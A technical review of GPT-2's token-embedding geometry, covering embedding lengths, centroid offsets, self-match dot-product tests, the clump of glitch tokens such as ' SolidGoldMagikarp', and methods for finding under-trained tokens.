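| Length | "SPONSORED", the byte pair 96 9A, "soDeliveryDate", "enegger", "Reviewer" | "at", "in", "on", "an", "for" |
| Length after gain | a three-byte fragment, "tremend", the byte pair 96 9A, "senal", "millenn" | a blank, the comma, the newline, "(", "-" |
| Length plus bias score | the comma, "the", a blank, "and", "-" | bytes FE, 11, 10, 07 and C0 |
| Length after gain, plus bias score | "the", the comma, "and", "a", "in" | byte C1, byte 06, "oreAndOnline", bytes 0F and 07 |

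The first row matches the general trend, with short vectors for common prepositions and long ones for odd strings. Molina saw no clear pattern among the highest tokens in the second row, but "tremend" and "millenn" look like BPE leftovers from "tremendous" and "millennium", and "senal" like a piece of "Arsenal".

In the last two rows the order reverses, and common words and punctuation come first. The final LayerNorm's bias raises the logits of common tokens in every context, so a long vector doesn't by itself make a token a likely prediction. However, these two rankings give the bias more weight than it has in the model, because Molina's sums leave out a factor of 27.7. A token's logit can be at most 27.7 × |g ⊙ e| + e · b, where 27.7 is √768, the length of the normalised final state. The sums show whether the bias raises or lowers a token's logit, but they don't rank tokens by their highest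 possible logit.

On the input side, the length of a token embedding affects how much it contributes to the sum of the token and position embeddings. Because the two are nearly at right angles, Gibson approximates the length of their sum as √(|e|² + C²), where |e| is the length of the token embedding and C is the length of the position embedding. C varies only moderately after the first 100 positions. If C were 3, a token embedding of length 3.5 would make up 58% of the sum's squared length, and one of length 4.5 would make up 69%. LayerNorm then rescales the whole sum, which preserves these shares. This somewhat supports the idea that rare tokens have longer vectors because they carry more information. But GPT-2 uses the same embedding weights for input and output, so the same lengths could just as well result from pressures on the output side.

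### How far the layout carries over to larger GPT-2 models

Another training run could put the information in coordinate 138 into a different coordinate or spread it over several, and the larger GPT-2 models have more coordinates, so relations between tokens are easier to compare across models. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took the same 20,000 randomly chosen tokens in all four sizes of GPT-2, computed the cosine between every pair, and correlated the results between models.

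For each of 500 tokens, they also counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation among its nearest neighbours. They call this count the token's intrinsic dimension.

| GPT-2 models compared | Correlation of cosines | Correlation of intrinsic dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Small and large | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Small and XL | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Medium and large | 0.71 | 0.79 |
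| Medium and XL | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Large and XL | 0.89 | 0.96 |

So the general arrangement of tokens in GPT-2-small approximates that of the larger models. Even the lowest correlation of cosines, 0.69, is far above what unrelated tables would give. Lee and colleagues suspect that shared training data is a large part of the reason. Two other models with a common tokenizer but different training data, GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B, had a correlation of only 0.32. But the correlations don't show which features the models share. If all four models separate tokens with a leading space from those without one, that alone would raise every number in the middle column.

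In GPT-2-medium, tokens with a low intrinsic dimension tend to have neighbours related in meaning. Random vectors have an average dimension of about 605. The neighbours of "police", which has a dimension of 577, include "cops", "NYPD" and "RCMP", while those of "oit", at 635, include "mathemat", "yip" and "CVE". Some word fragments are neighbours of several unrelated tokens. For example, "mathemat" is also a neighbour of "acial" and "ussed", and "theless" is a neighbour of "But", "conspiring" and "oit". These are only a few examples, but they resemble the neighbourhoods of rare tokens in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

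Lee and colleagues also approximated each embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Most tokens had similar weights, but some had a similarity of zero, which happens when a token shares no neighbours between the two models. Lee and colleagues suggested that these might be under-trained tokens still close to their random starting values.

The evidence for this in GPT-2 is weak. In GPT-2-medium, their method found 3,581 tokens with unstable neighbours, and Land and Bartolo list 967 tokens as suspected to be under-trained. The two lists share 106 tokens, but a random selection of 3,581 tokens would share about 69 with Land and Bartolo's list. Most of the 3,581 must therefore have unstable neighbours for some other reason. Updates from the output side would also have moved an unseen token's embedding away from its starting value.

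### Rare tokens that are short

Given those constant pushes, one would expect unseen tokens to have some of the longest vectors, and a few strange tokens do. The embedding of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which hardly ever occurs in OpenWebText, is among the 20 longest in GPT-2-small and has one of the five lowest values in coordinate 138. "natureconservancy", which appears in image addresses on a conservation charity's website, also has one of the longest vectors.

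But the survey also found a tight clump of apparently useless tokens with short vectors. Many seem to come from machine-readable text such as web-page code. Their lengths are almost identical and their values in coordinate 138 are similar and low, though neither is at the very end of its range. Their coordinate 138 values suggest that they are rare, even though their lengths resemble those of common tokens. A test of which tokens' embeddings match themselves best revealed several of them.

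The survey's best guess was that the clump is a wastebasket for tokens that were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in WebText. But GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model, could continue some of the odd strings with working web addresses and real product data, so it had evidently learned something about them. This is weak evidence against the guess, since GPT-3 was trained on more text than GPT-2 and had more capacity to learn obscure strings.

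The overall correlation between frequency and length can't show whether length rises steadily as tokens become rarer and then drops for tokens that training text never contained. Even a clump of 500 such tokens would be only 1% of the vocabulary, too few to change a figure like −0.63 by much.

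## 2021–2023: Almost every token matches itself best

The short, clumped tokens turned up in the December 2021 survey, which removed all 12 blocks from GPT-2-small to see what remained. Without the blocks, a token's embedding goes straight from the input table to the output table. If the position embeddings and the final LayerNorm are left out too, the logit of token j after token i is eⱼ · eᵢ. This is the zero-layer model, and a 50,257 × 50,257 table of dot products describes all its behaviour.

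The zero-layer model is useless for predicting the next token. Because eⱼ · eᵢ equals eᵢ · eⱼ, it gives " York" after "New" the same logit as "New" after " York", so it can't represent which token tends to follow which. OpenAI also didn't train GPT-2 to work this way. But the model does show that almost every token's embedding has a larger dot product with itself than with any other embedding in the vocabulary.

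*Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) defines the task of finding the vector in a set that has the largest dot product with a given vector, and distinguishes it from finding the nearest vector or the one with the highest cosine. Every token would automatically match itself best by distance or cosine, because every vector has distance 0 from itself and cosine 1 with itself, but the dot product doesn't guarantee this.

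### When another token scores higher

Take two tokens with embeddings u and v at an angle θ. The dot product of u with itself is |u|², and its dot product with v is |u| |v| cos θ. Dividing both by |u| shows that v outscores u on u's own row exactly when

|v| cos θ > |u|.

The dot product of u with v is larger than that of u with itself only when the part of v that lies along u is longer than u. Suppose u = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, and v = (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. Their dot product is 14, while u's dot product with itself is only 9. The cosine of the angle between them is 14/15, so the part of v along u has length 5 × 14/15, or about 4.67, which is more than 3. The vector w = (0, 4, −3) also has length 5, but its dot product with u is only 5 because its direction is further from u's.

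Because a cosine is never more than 1, an embedding can have a larger dot product with another embedding than with itself only if the other one is longer. If all the embeddings had the same length, every token would match itself best (unless two embeddings were identical). The longest embedding in the table always matches itself best, and two tokens can never both match each other better than they match themselves.

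In GPT-2-small, an embedding one standard deviation shorter than average has length 3.52, and one that is one standard deviation longer than average has length 4.40. The shorter embedding has a larger dot product with the longer one than with itself only if their cosine exceeds 3.52/4.40, or 0.80. Few pairs are that similar. Averaged over all pairs, the dot product equals the squared length of the centroid, about 4.4, whereas an embedding's dot product with itself averages about 16. Unsurprisingly, then, nearly every token in this table matches itself best.

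### Why tokens near the centroid are easily outscored

The common shift of the embeddings creates a second way to lose a self-match. Write u = m + a and v = m + b, where m is the centroid and a and b are the two tokens' deviations from it. Then

u · v − u · u = m · (b − a) + a · b − |a|²,

and v outscores u when this is positive. The first term measures how much further v lies along the centroid's direction. The second measures how similar the two deviations are, and the third depends only on u's distance from the centroid.

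For a token exactly at the centroid, a is zero and the condition becomes m · b > 0. Any token that lies further than average along the centroid's direction then scores higher than the centroid token itself, regardless of meaning, and the top match is the token that lies furthest in that direction.

GPT-2-small's embeddings lie between 1.54 and 4.83 from the centroid, with a median of about 3.3, and the centroid has length 2.1. Suppose that a is at right angles to both m and b, so the two tokens share only the shift. For a token at the median distance to match v better than itself, v would have to lie about 5.1 further along the centroid's direction than average, which is impossible because no embedding is more than 4.83 from the centroid. A token at this distance with a at right angles to m can therefore match another token better than itself only if the two are similar. For the token closest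 to the centroid, v would have to lie only 1.1 further along the centroid's direction than average.

GPT-Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, is an extreme case. Its embeddings share such a large offset that m · b far exceeds the other terms, and the same comparison returns the longest vector in the table for every token. Subtracting the average embedding makes the table look normal.

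After centring, some tokens still don't match themselves best. With m subtracted, v outscores u as a match for u if |b| times the cosine between a and b exceeds |a|. If |a| is 1.54 and |b| is 3.3, a cosine of 0.47 is enough. If several rare tokens have short deviations in roughly the same direction, one long vector in that direction can outscore them all.

### The exceptions in the 2021 survey

The survey showed examples of the exceptions but didn't count them. There is a fairly complete explanation for one kind, in which the top match for a token with a leading space is the same word without the space. The two versions have similar embeddings, and the embedding of the one without the space tends to be longer. In most such pairs, though, the longer embedding isn't long enough to be the top match. It has to be 11% longer (one standard deviation of length in this table) at a cosine of 0.9,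 and 25% longer at a cosine of 0.8.

Single-byte tokens are another kind of exception. Many characters outside the English alphabet have their own tokens, so the tokens for their separate bytes seldom appear. The survey suggested that stray binary files, which contain bytes that normal text doesn't, might have got into the training text or the text used to build the tokenizer. The exceptions aren't evidence of this, because the tokenizer would have had a token for each byte anyway.

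Many of the remaining exceptions look like web-page code, and in many of these pairs the longer vector is "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". This vector is very long and has a very low value in coordinate 138, and both traits are associated with lying far along the centroid's direction. A token that lies far in that direction can match a short vector better than that vector matches itself, even if the two tokens are unrelated.

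The encoding error that produces the garbled "ÃÂ" strings makes them longer each time it repeats, and the vocabulary has separate tokens for runs of different lengths. Distinguishing a run of 16 characters from a run of 32 does little to help GPT-2 predict text. If the two tokens' embedding vectors point in nearly the same direction, and one vector is slightly longer, the shorter one can score higher against the longer one than against itself.

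"conservancy" looks out of place among these tokens because it is an ordinary English word. The only clue in the survey was "natureconservancy", part of an image address. The token "conservancy" has no leading space, but the word in running prose nearly always follows one, so the tokenizer would encode it differently there. BPE probably created "conservancy" as a step toward "natureconservancy", just as it created " TheNitrome" as a step toward " TheNitromeFan". If so, the token is left over from building the longer one and is rarely used, even though the word is fairly common.

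### Is the clump a wastebasket?

Many of the short vectors in these pairs belong to the tight clump that the survey guessed was a wastebasket. The guess rested partly on the strings being so specific. They refer to a mobile game, a conservation charity and a bridal shop, as if BPE had run on a sample of the web in which those sites were heavily overrepresented. GPT-3 could continue some of the strings, but this was only weak evidence against the guess.

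Retrained models give a better test, because they show whether the clump was peculiar to OpenAI's training run. *GPT2 is unigram-ist* (2024) examined GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained from scratch, and found that the extremely rare tokens again lay close together in a medium-sized one. It also searched for a single final state whose logits would reproduce each token's overall frequency, estimated from about a billion tokens of OpenWebText. The best fit systematically gave the rarest tokens too much probability, as if the model did not distinguish between tokens below a certain frequency. Nearly identical embeddings would have this effect, since any final state gives them nearly the same logit.

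So rare tokens seem to clump together whenever a model like GPT-2 trains with this vocabulary. The word "wastebasket" may still suggest too much purpose, because the shared pushes from the output side can be enough to bring unseen tokens together, as they were for C and D in the earlier example. But those pushes don't explain why the vectors in GPT-2-small's clump are short.

### The comparison repeated in February 2023

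These tokens drew much more attention in early 2023. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins describe grouping GPT-2's tokens into clusters and repeatedly finding the same strange tokens nearest to the clusters' centres. These tokens were also the closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, and some of them made GPT-3 behave erratically when users asked for them.

In February, a participant in SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for an explanation in GPT-2's weights. The participant's code computed the dot product of every pair of output embeddings and printed each token whose embedding had a larger dot product with another token's embedding than with itself. The participant reported similar behaviour in all four sizes of GPT-2 and listed the tokens for the smallest and the largest.

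This looks like the 2021 test, but the matrix was different. The survey used the raw embedding table. The 2023 code loaded GPT-2 through the TransformerLens library, which adjusts the output embeddings first. The documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes three default steps that matter here:

1. Multiply each coordinate of every output embedding by the final LayerNorm's gain.
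2. Subtract from each resulting vector the mean of its own coordinates.
3. Subtract the average output embedding of the whole vocabulary.

Step 2, like merging the gain and subtracting the centroid, leaves GPT-2's probabilities unchanged, because the normalised final state has no component in the direction that step 2 removes. Together, the three steps turn an embedding e into g ⊙ (e − m), apart from the small correction in step 2. If the defaults were the same in early 2023, the second test compared the tokens' deviations from the centroid, rescaled by the gain.

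Anyone who repeats the test needs to check whether the loader has changed the weights, because the same comparison can give a different list of tokens when it runs on a different matrix. TransformerLens's developers recommend a new loader in version 3, which they say keeps the raw weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

| Model | Top match | Tokens that it outscores |
|---|---|---|
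| GPT-2-small | " pione" | 42 single bytes; " externalTo", " externalToEVA", "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "rawdownload", "quickShip", "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline", " TheNitrome", " サーティ", "龍" plus part of another character |
| GPT-2-small | " RandomRedditor" | 2 single bytes |
| GPT-2-small | "ÃÂÃÂ" | the runs of 4, 8 and 16 "ÃÂ" |
| GPT-2-small | byte DE | byte DD |
| GPT-2-xl | "rawdownload" | the runs of 4, 8 and 16 "ÃÂ"; " pione", " practition", "aditional", " antidepress", " unintention"; " externalTo", " externalToEVA", "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "cloneembedreportprint", "ActionCode", "StreamerBot", "ThumbnailImage", "Orderable", "isSpecial", "DeliveryDate", "quickShip", "oreAnd", "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline", "Nitrome", " TheNitrome", " RandomRedditor", " サーティ", "龍" plus part of another character, "士" after part of another character |
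| GPT-2-xl | "embedreportprint" | "ÃÂÃÂ" |
| GPT-2-xl | "reportprint" | " subur" |
| GPT-2-xl | byte 01 | "ortunately" |
| GPT-2-xl | byte 11 | " councill" |

GPT-2-small has 59 exceptions, about 0.12% of the vocabulary, and 53 of them have " pione" as their top match. The GPT-2-xl list has 33 tokens, 29 of which have "rawdownload" as their top match. That list leaves out unprintable tokens, so the totals for the two models aren't comparable. GPT-2-small has 14 exceptions among printable tokens.

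Because the 53 tokens share one top match, they probably lie close together, or at least point the same way, even after the centroid is removed. If a group of embeddings lies close to some point c, each of them has a dot product of about c · v with any other vector v, so the same v is the top match for the whole group. Tokens scattered in unrelated directions would have various top matches.

### Which tokens are on the lists

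Of the 45 bytes in GPT-2-small's list, 12 are among the 13 that can't occur in valid UTF-8 text, and 32 are the ASCII control characters other than newline. The remaining byte, DD, begins characters in Syriac and a few other scripts that English web pages rarely contain. All the bytes for ordinary letters, digits and punctuation match themselves.

This agrees with Land and Bartolo's finding that the same control characters look untrained. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a search for rare tokens in OpenWebText, also lists these characters among the least frequent tokens, though its author was unsure how often GPT-2 itself had seen them.

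File counts also partly fit the printable exceptions. Both models' lists include "InstoreAndOnline" and " TheNitrome", which don't appear in OpenWebText. GPT-2-xl's list also has tokens that occur in a few files, such as "oreAnd", "Nitrome" and " practition". But " TheNitromeFan" is missing from OpenWebText too and still matches itself best in both models, so a zero count there doesn't determine whether a token is an exception. WebText may have contained the token.

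### Why the lists differ

The 2021 and 2023 tests gave different results for the same model. The 2023 list for GPT-2-small contains no ordinary word whose top match is the same word without its leading space, and "conservancy" isn't on it. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which was often the longer vector in 2021, was not the top match for any token in 2023.

Subtracting the centroid would produce much of this. A word without its leading space gains its advantage from lying further along the centroid's direction, as measured by the term m · (b − a) above, and subtracting the centroid m removes that term. The same is true of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The missing pairs therefore support the survey's explanation of the leading-space exceptions, but not conclusively, because the 2023 test also applied the gain and neither test varied one adjustment at a time.

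The gain may have helped " pione" become the main top match. It is a BPE leftover from words like " pioneer", and similar leftovers came near the top of Molina's ranking by length after the gain was applied. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of GPT-2's longest output embeddings belong to low-frequency tokens, including glitch tokens, whether or not the centroid is subtracted. A rare token can therefore have a short vector that fails to match itself best, or a long one that outscores a short vector's match with itself.

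Which of the two a given token becomes seems to depend on the training run. In GPT-2-small, " pione" outscores "rawdownload", but in GPT-2-xl the order is reversed. The exceptions are much more stable than the top matches. Of the 14 printable exceptions in GPT-2-small, all but "rawdownload" are also exceptions in GPT-2-xl.

GPT-2-xl adds 20 printable tokens, eight of them pieces of ordinary words, such as " subur" and " antidepress". Random vectors get closer to right angles as dimensions increase, with typical cosines of about 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.025 in 1,600. Chance matches should therefore become rarer, so the model's extra dimensions don't easily explain the additions. More likely, the rare tokens in GPT-2-xl share a direction more strongly or differ more in length. The published lists don't include the cosines or lengths needed to tell which.

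In the 2023 test, GPT-2-small was expected to output " pione", or a word beginning with it, when asked for one of the tokens that " pione" outscores. The model failed to output those tokens, but it didn't output " pione" instead. The model's final state doesn't have to point along a token's own embedding, so losing a self-match doesn't by itself determine what GPT-2 predicts or whether it can output the token.

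## 2023–2024: Where the tokens missing from training lie

In January 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins were looking for prompts that would make a language model produce a chosen output, and wanted to know how its token embeddings were arranged. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it. Most of the groups contained related words. But when they looked for the token nearest to each group's centre, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which were unrelated to the words in those groups.

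They asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". They then tested all 50,257 tokens with similar requests to a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and retested the ones it seemed to fail on with ChatGPT. This left 374 tokens, of which they judged 133 truly strange. GPT-3 responded to these with evasions, insults or unrelated words. The other 241 were mostly pieces of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Such a mistake suggests that the model had learned the token well and was completing the word it usually appears in.

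Some leftovers of BPE also turned up in the answers. About 15% of GPT-3's completions contained " newcom", and "senal" and "volunte" appeared repeatedly. The top match for most of GPT-2-small's exceptions, " pione", is a similar leftover, so unusually long output embeddings might explain both. But OpenAI hasn't released GPT-3's weights, so outsiders can't check this, and Rumbelow and Watkins saw no preference for " newcom" in GPT-2 or GPT-J.

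### Opposite ends in GPT-2-small and GPT-2-xl

In GPT-2-small and GPT-J, many of the strange tokens were among the closest to the centroid of the vocabulary. In GPT-2-xl, they tended to be among the farthest from it. Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected, incorrectly, that these tokens were the ones closest to the origin.

| Model | Nearest token's distance from centroid | Mean distance | Farthest token's distance | Where the strange tokens concentrate |
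|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 5.57 | Nearest |
| GPT-2-xl | 1.10 | 1.84 | 3.34 | Farthest |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.31 | Nearest |

The 21 tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2-small are twelve control characters, six of the thirteen bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8, and the strings " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome". At least 20 of the 21 also failed the self-match test of February 2023. In GPT-2-xl, similar tokens are the 20 farthest from the centroid, at distances between 3.32 and 3.34, while the nearest are common tokens such as "'re" and " It".

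Strange strings lie at different distances from the centroid, however. GPT-2-small's farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate" (5.41) and "inventoryQuantity" (5.23), but the username " gmaxwell" is at 3.26, close to the average. Fragments like "theless" and "lihood", which aren't especially rare, are also among the farthest. These far tokens are probably all predictable from context. After the beginning of "nevertheless", "theless" is almost certain, and a long vector lets the model give it a very high logit. The same could be true of shop-page code that GPT-2 saw a few times in a fixed order. Distance from the centroid alone is therefore a poor measure of rarity.

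The farthest token, "SPONSORED", is at a distance of 5.57, so the maximum of 4.83 used earlier was too low. That figure ruled out a token at the median distance losing its self-match to an unrelated token. The corrected maximum doesn't strictly rule this out, but the unrelated token's embedding would need a length of at least 7.2, far above the average of 3.96.

### Testing for a clump

The 21 tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2-small lie between 1.5305 and 1.5370 from it. Readers of *Mapping the semantic void*, a study of GPT-J's embeddings, pointed out that random vectors in many dimensions also lie at nearly equal distances from any fixed point. The similar distances therefore don't show that the tokens form a tight clump.

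The size of the spread can distinguish the two cases. If a vector has D independent random coordinates with equal variance, the standard deviation of its length is about 1/√(2D) of the average length. That is 2.6% in GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions and 1.1% in GPT-J's 4,096. If about 60 tokens were scattered at random around GPT-2-small's centroid, the distances of the nearest 21 should span about 5%, but they span only 0.4%.

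The tokens probably share most of their deviation from the centroid. Each token's deviation is c + r, where c is common to the group and r is the rest. Their distances from the centroid then vary mainly with the part of r that lies along c. The distances of the nearest 21 of 60 tokens span a range of 0.0065, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.0034 along c. If r varies equally in all 768 directions, its length is about 0.0034 × √768, or 0.09. The tokens would then be about 0.13 from one another, although they are 1.53 from the centroid.

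This estimate is rough, but it fits the other evidence. The 2021 survey found a clump with almost identical lengths and similar values in coordinate 138, and 53 of the 59 exceptions in the 2023 test had the same top match. The estimate also explains why the clump's vectors are short. The centroid has length 2.1, so a vector within 1.54 of it can be no longer than about 3.6, which is below the average length.

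GPT-2-xl's strange tokens are far from the centroid, so their failed self-matches need another explanation. For any vectors a and b,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b.

If token b outscores token a on a's own row, then a · b is larger than |a|², so |a − b|² is smaller than |b|² − |a|². Measured from the centroid, " TheNitrome" has length 3.324 and "rawdownload", which outscores it, has length 3.340, so the two can be at most 0.32 apart. The 2023 test also applied the LayerNorm gain, so this limit is exact only if the gain is the same in every coordinate. When a token is in a tight clump far from the centroid, its top match can be a neighbour that is only slightly longer, instead of the token itself. All five top matches in the GPT-2-xl list are among the 20 tokens farthest from the centroid.

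### Why the same tokens were always nearest

The odd tokens also turned up as neighbours of individual tokens. When Rumbelow and Watkins listed the nearest tokens by cosine similarity, they got similar lists for almost any starting token, and the odd ones seemed "closer to everything than anything else is". A commenter identified this as hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional data for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubness also occurs in music collections, where some songs appear similar to an implausible number of others.

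In high dimensions, the deviations of unrelated tokens from the centroid are nearly at right angles, so the Pythagorean theorem gives the approximate distance between the tokens. In GPT-2-small, two unrelated ordinary tokens, each 3.39 from the centroid, are about √(3.39² + 3.39²) = 4.79 apart. An ordinary token and a token in the clump, which is 1.53 from the centroid, are about √(3.39² + 1.53²) = 3.72 apart. The clump token is nearer because it is closer to the centroid, even though it is no more related to the ordinary token.

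The centre of a k-means group is an average of many tokens, which brings it closer to the overall centroid. If the members of a large group have deviations from the overall centroid with an average cosine of 0.2 with one another, a typical member is 3.03 from the group's centre, while a clump token is about 2.15 from it. The average cosine would have to reach about 0.4 for a typical member to be as close to the centre as the clump token. A group of related words can therefore have " TheNitrome" as the token nearest to its centre.

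A vector that points in roughly the centroid's direction has a higher cosine with every token, even if it isn't close to the centroid, because every token's embedding has a component in that direction. In GPT-2-small, if the clump's deviation from the centroid is at right angles to the centroid, an ordinary token has a cosine of about 0.43 with a clump token and 0.28 with an unrelated ordinary token. Subtracting the centroid removes this difference.

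Hubness therefore explains why central tokens appear in so many lists, but not why they are central. In GPT-2-xl, the effect on Euclidean distance should be reversed. By the same calculation, two ordinary tokens are about 2.60 apart, while an ordinary token is about 3.80 from a token in the farthest group.

### Asking the models to repeat the tokens

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins tested them with a pattern to continue. Each prompt contained three strings in quotation marks, each followed by a copy, and then a fourth string for the model to copy.

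| Model | Odd tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

All three models had much more trouble with the odd tokens than with nonsense, so the problem isn't that the strings are unfamiliar. An odd string can be a single token that the model was hardly trained on, while a nonsense string is made up of several tokens that it was trained on well.

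GPT-2-xl, whose odd tokens are far from the centroid, repeated them best, which fits Rumbelow and Watkins's suggestion that closeness to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat. The gap between GPT-2-small's 21% and GPT-2-xl's 51% is too large to be chance, and GPT-2-small's lower score on ordinary words explains only a little of it. But GPT-2-xl also has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2-small. GPT-J is larger still, but it was trained on different text and has separate input and output tables. Because the three models differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of distance.

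Comparing tokens within one model would be better but still inconclusive. In GPT-2-small, " externalToEVA" is near the centroid and "inventoryQuantity" is far from it, but the second probably appeared more often in the training data. The scoring is also lenient, because a model can reproduce the string "EStreamFrame" from smaller tokens without producing the single token, so some successes may not be evidence about that token's output embedding.

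### Unchanged starting values or pressure from the output side

Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that the odd embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values, because the tokens rarely or never occurred in training. If so, different starting values could explain why the distances differ across the three models.

In GPT-2-small, something moved the clumped embeddings a long way from their initial values, and in much the same direction. OpenAI's code draws the initial values in the embedding table at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives vectors of length 0.02 × √768, or 0.55. Vectors still at those values would be about 2.17 from the trained model's centroid and 0.78 from one another. The clump is 1.53 from the centroid, and its members seem to be much closer together than 0.78. Weight decay could have brought them together by shrinking them all toward zero,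 but then they would lie at the origin, 2.1 from the centroid.

In a reply to the discovery, Neel Nanda pointed to GPT-2's tied weights, meaning that the model uses one table for both input and output embeddings. In a tied table, only gradients from the output side move an unseen token's embedding. With separate tables, the token's input embedding would receive no gradient and stay near its starting value, while its output embedding would move. Nanda understood from someone who had worked on GPT-3 that it has separate tables. If so, the location of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's table can't explain GPT-3's strange answers, even though the two models share a vocabulary.

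Unlike GPT-2, GPT-J has separate input and output embedding tables, and its input embeddings fit the starting-value explanation well. The 19 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins list as nearest the centroid lie between 0.0618 and 0.0636 from it, a spread of 2.8%. Random scatter in 4,096 dimensions would give a spread of roughly 1.5 to 2%. So these tokens seem to differ from the centroid by small amounts in unrelated directions, whereas GPT-2-small's clump together.

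Untouched embeddings lie at GPT-J's centroid, which *Mapping the semantic void* puts 1.718 from the origin. Xiao, in *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, noticed a likely reason they aren't near the origin. GPT-J's original code adds one learned bias vector to every token embedding, whereas Hugging Face's version has no separate bias. If the conversion added this vector to every row, a token whose own row is almost zero would end up near the bias vector. The centroid would be there too if the other rows roughly cancel out on average.

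Tikhonov combined the two ideas, suggesting that such tokens start at random positions and that the loss then pushes them into the centre of the cloud because it penalises them in every context. This could be true of GPT-2-small, but not of GPT-J's input table, which those penalties don't affect, or of GPT-2-xl, where the same tokens ended up on the outside of the cloud.

### Two ways to keep a logit low

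Nanda described two ways for a model to avoid predicting a token. It can give the token a very small output vector and a large negative bias, or a large output vector that points against some direction in which the final state always has a component.

In GPT-2 the final LayerNorm's bias, b, takes the place of an output bias. Let a be a token's deviation from the centroid. Compared with the average logit in the same context, the token's logit is

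a · b + a · (g ⊙ x̂),

where x̂ is the normalised final state and g is the gain. The first term is the same in every context. In Nanda's first method, a is short, which keeps the second term small, and points against b. In the second, a is long and gets much of its negative logit from a component that x̂ has in every context.

Nanda plotted this constant term against token frequency in OpenWebText. It mostly followed frequency, but the rarest tokens split into two groups, one with very short centred vectors and strongly negative bias scores, and the other with long vectors and less negative scores. He also compared each token's input length with its output length after applying the gain. The two lengths were correlated for most tokens, but not for the rare ones.

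One can infer that GPT-2-small mostly uses the first method for its unseen tokens and GPT-2-xl the second. Suppose that both models keep an unseen token's logit 20 below the average. GPT-2-small's deviation has length 1.53, so its final states need an average component of at least 13 in the opposite direction. GPT-2-xl's deviation has length 3.33, so its final states need a component of at least 6. The distances are compatible with this inference, but confirming it would require splitting the same tokens' logits into the two terms in both models. That still wouldn't explain why training led to different methods, which is why Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to study checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training.

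### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

If unseen tokens can be near the centroid in one model and far from it in another, searching at a fixed end of the distance ranking will miss them in some models. Land and Bartolo (2024) instead measured how close each token is to tokens that training certainly never contained. For a model with tied weights, their method works as follows:

1. Choose some tokens known to be unused.
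2. Average their output embeddings to get a reference vector.
3. Rank every token by its cosine distance from the reference, which is 1 minus the cosine. A small distance makes a token suspicious.

This works wherever the unused tokens ended up, as long as they point in a common direction, which is likely because the output side pushes them all the same way. In a model with separate input and output tables, a short input embedding can also identify an unused token, since weight decay shrinks the embedding and no gradient restores it.

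A shift shared by all the vectors weakens both measures, and Land and Bartolo also considered variants that centre the vectors first. By the estimates above, an ordinary token in GPT-2-small would be at a cosine distance of about 0.57 from the clump's average before centring and about 1 after it, while members of the clump would be close to 0 in both cases. *Mapping the semantic void* reports lengths of 1.74 to 2.24 for all tokens in GPT-J, where the untouched tokens are only slightly shorter than the typical length of 2. Distance from the centroid separates them far better, at 0.06 for untouched tokens and 1.00 for typical ones.

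To check the rankings, Land and Bartolo used OLMo, an open model with public training data, and compared the indicators with token counts in that data. The tokens with the lowest values did rarely appear in it. For models without public training data, they took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% with every prompt. GPT-2-medium had the fewest confirmed tokens, GPT-2-xl had more, and GPT-J had the most.

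The 2% cutoff determines the number of candidates, so that number doesn't estimate how many under-trained tokens GPT-2 has. The confirmed number isn't a complete count either, because a model may copy a token it has rarely seen. GPT-2-xl has a higher confirmed number than the smaller GPT-2-medium, which doesn't support the idea that GPT-2-xl is unusually good at repeating odd tokens. The comparison is loose, though, because Land and Bartolo tested a different set of tokens and measured the probability of the token itself.

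*glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports that most of the low-count tokens it tested behaved as glitch tokens, but a token's count doesn't always predict its behaviour. The list of glitch tokens it started from also included ".[", which occurs in 20,604 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files, mainly in references copied from Wikipedia. Conversely, "cffffcc" never occurs in OpenWebText, yet GPT-2 almost always continues it with "00" and then text in the style of the game Warcraft, where "cffffcc00" is a code for yellow text. GPT-2 must have learned this in training, so WebText very probably contained the token.

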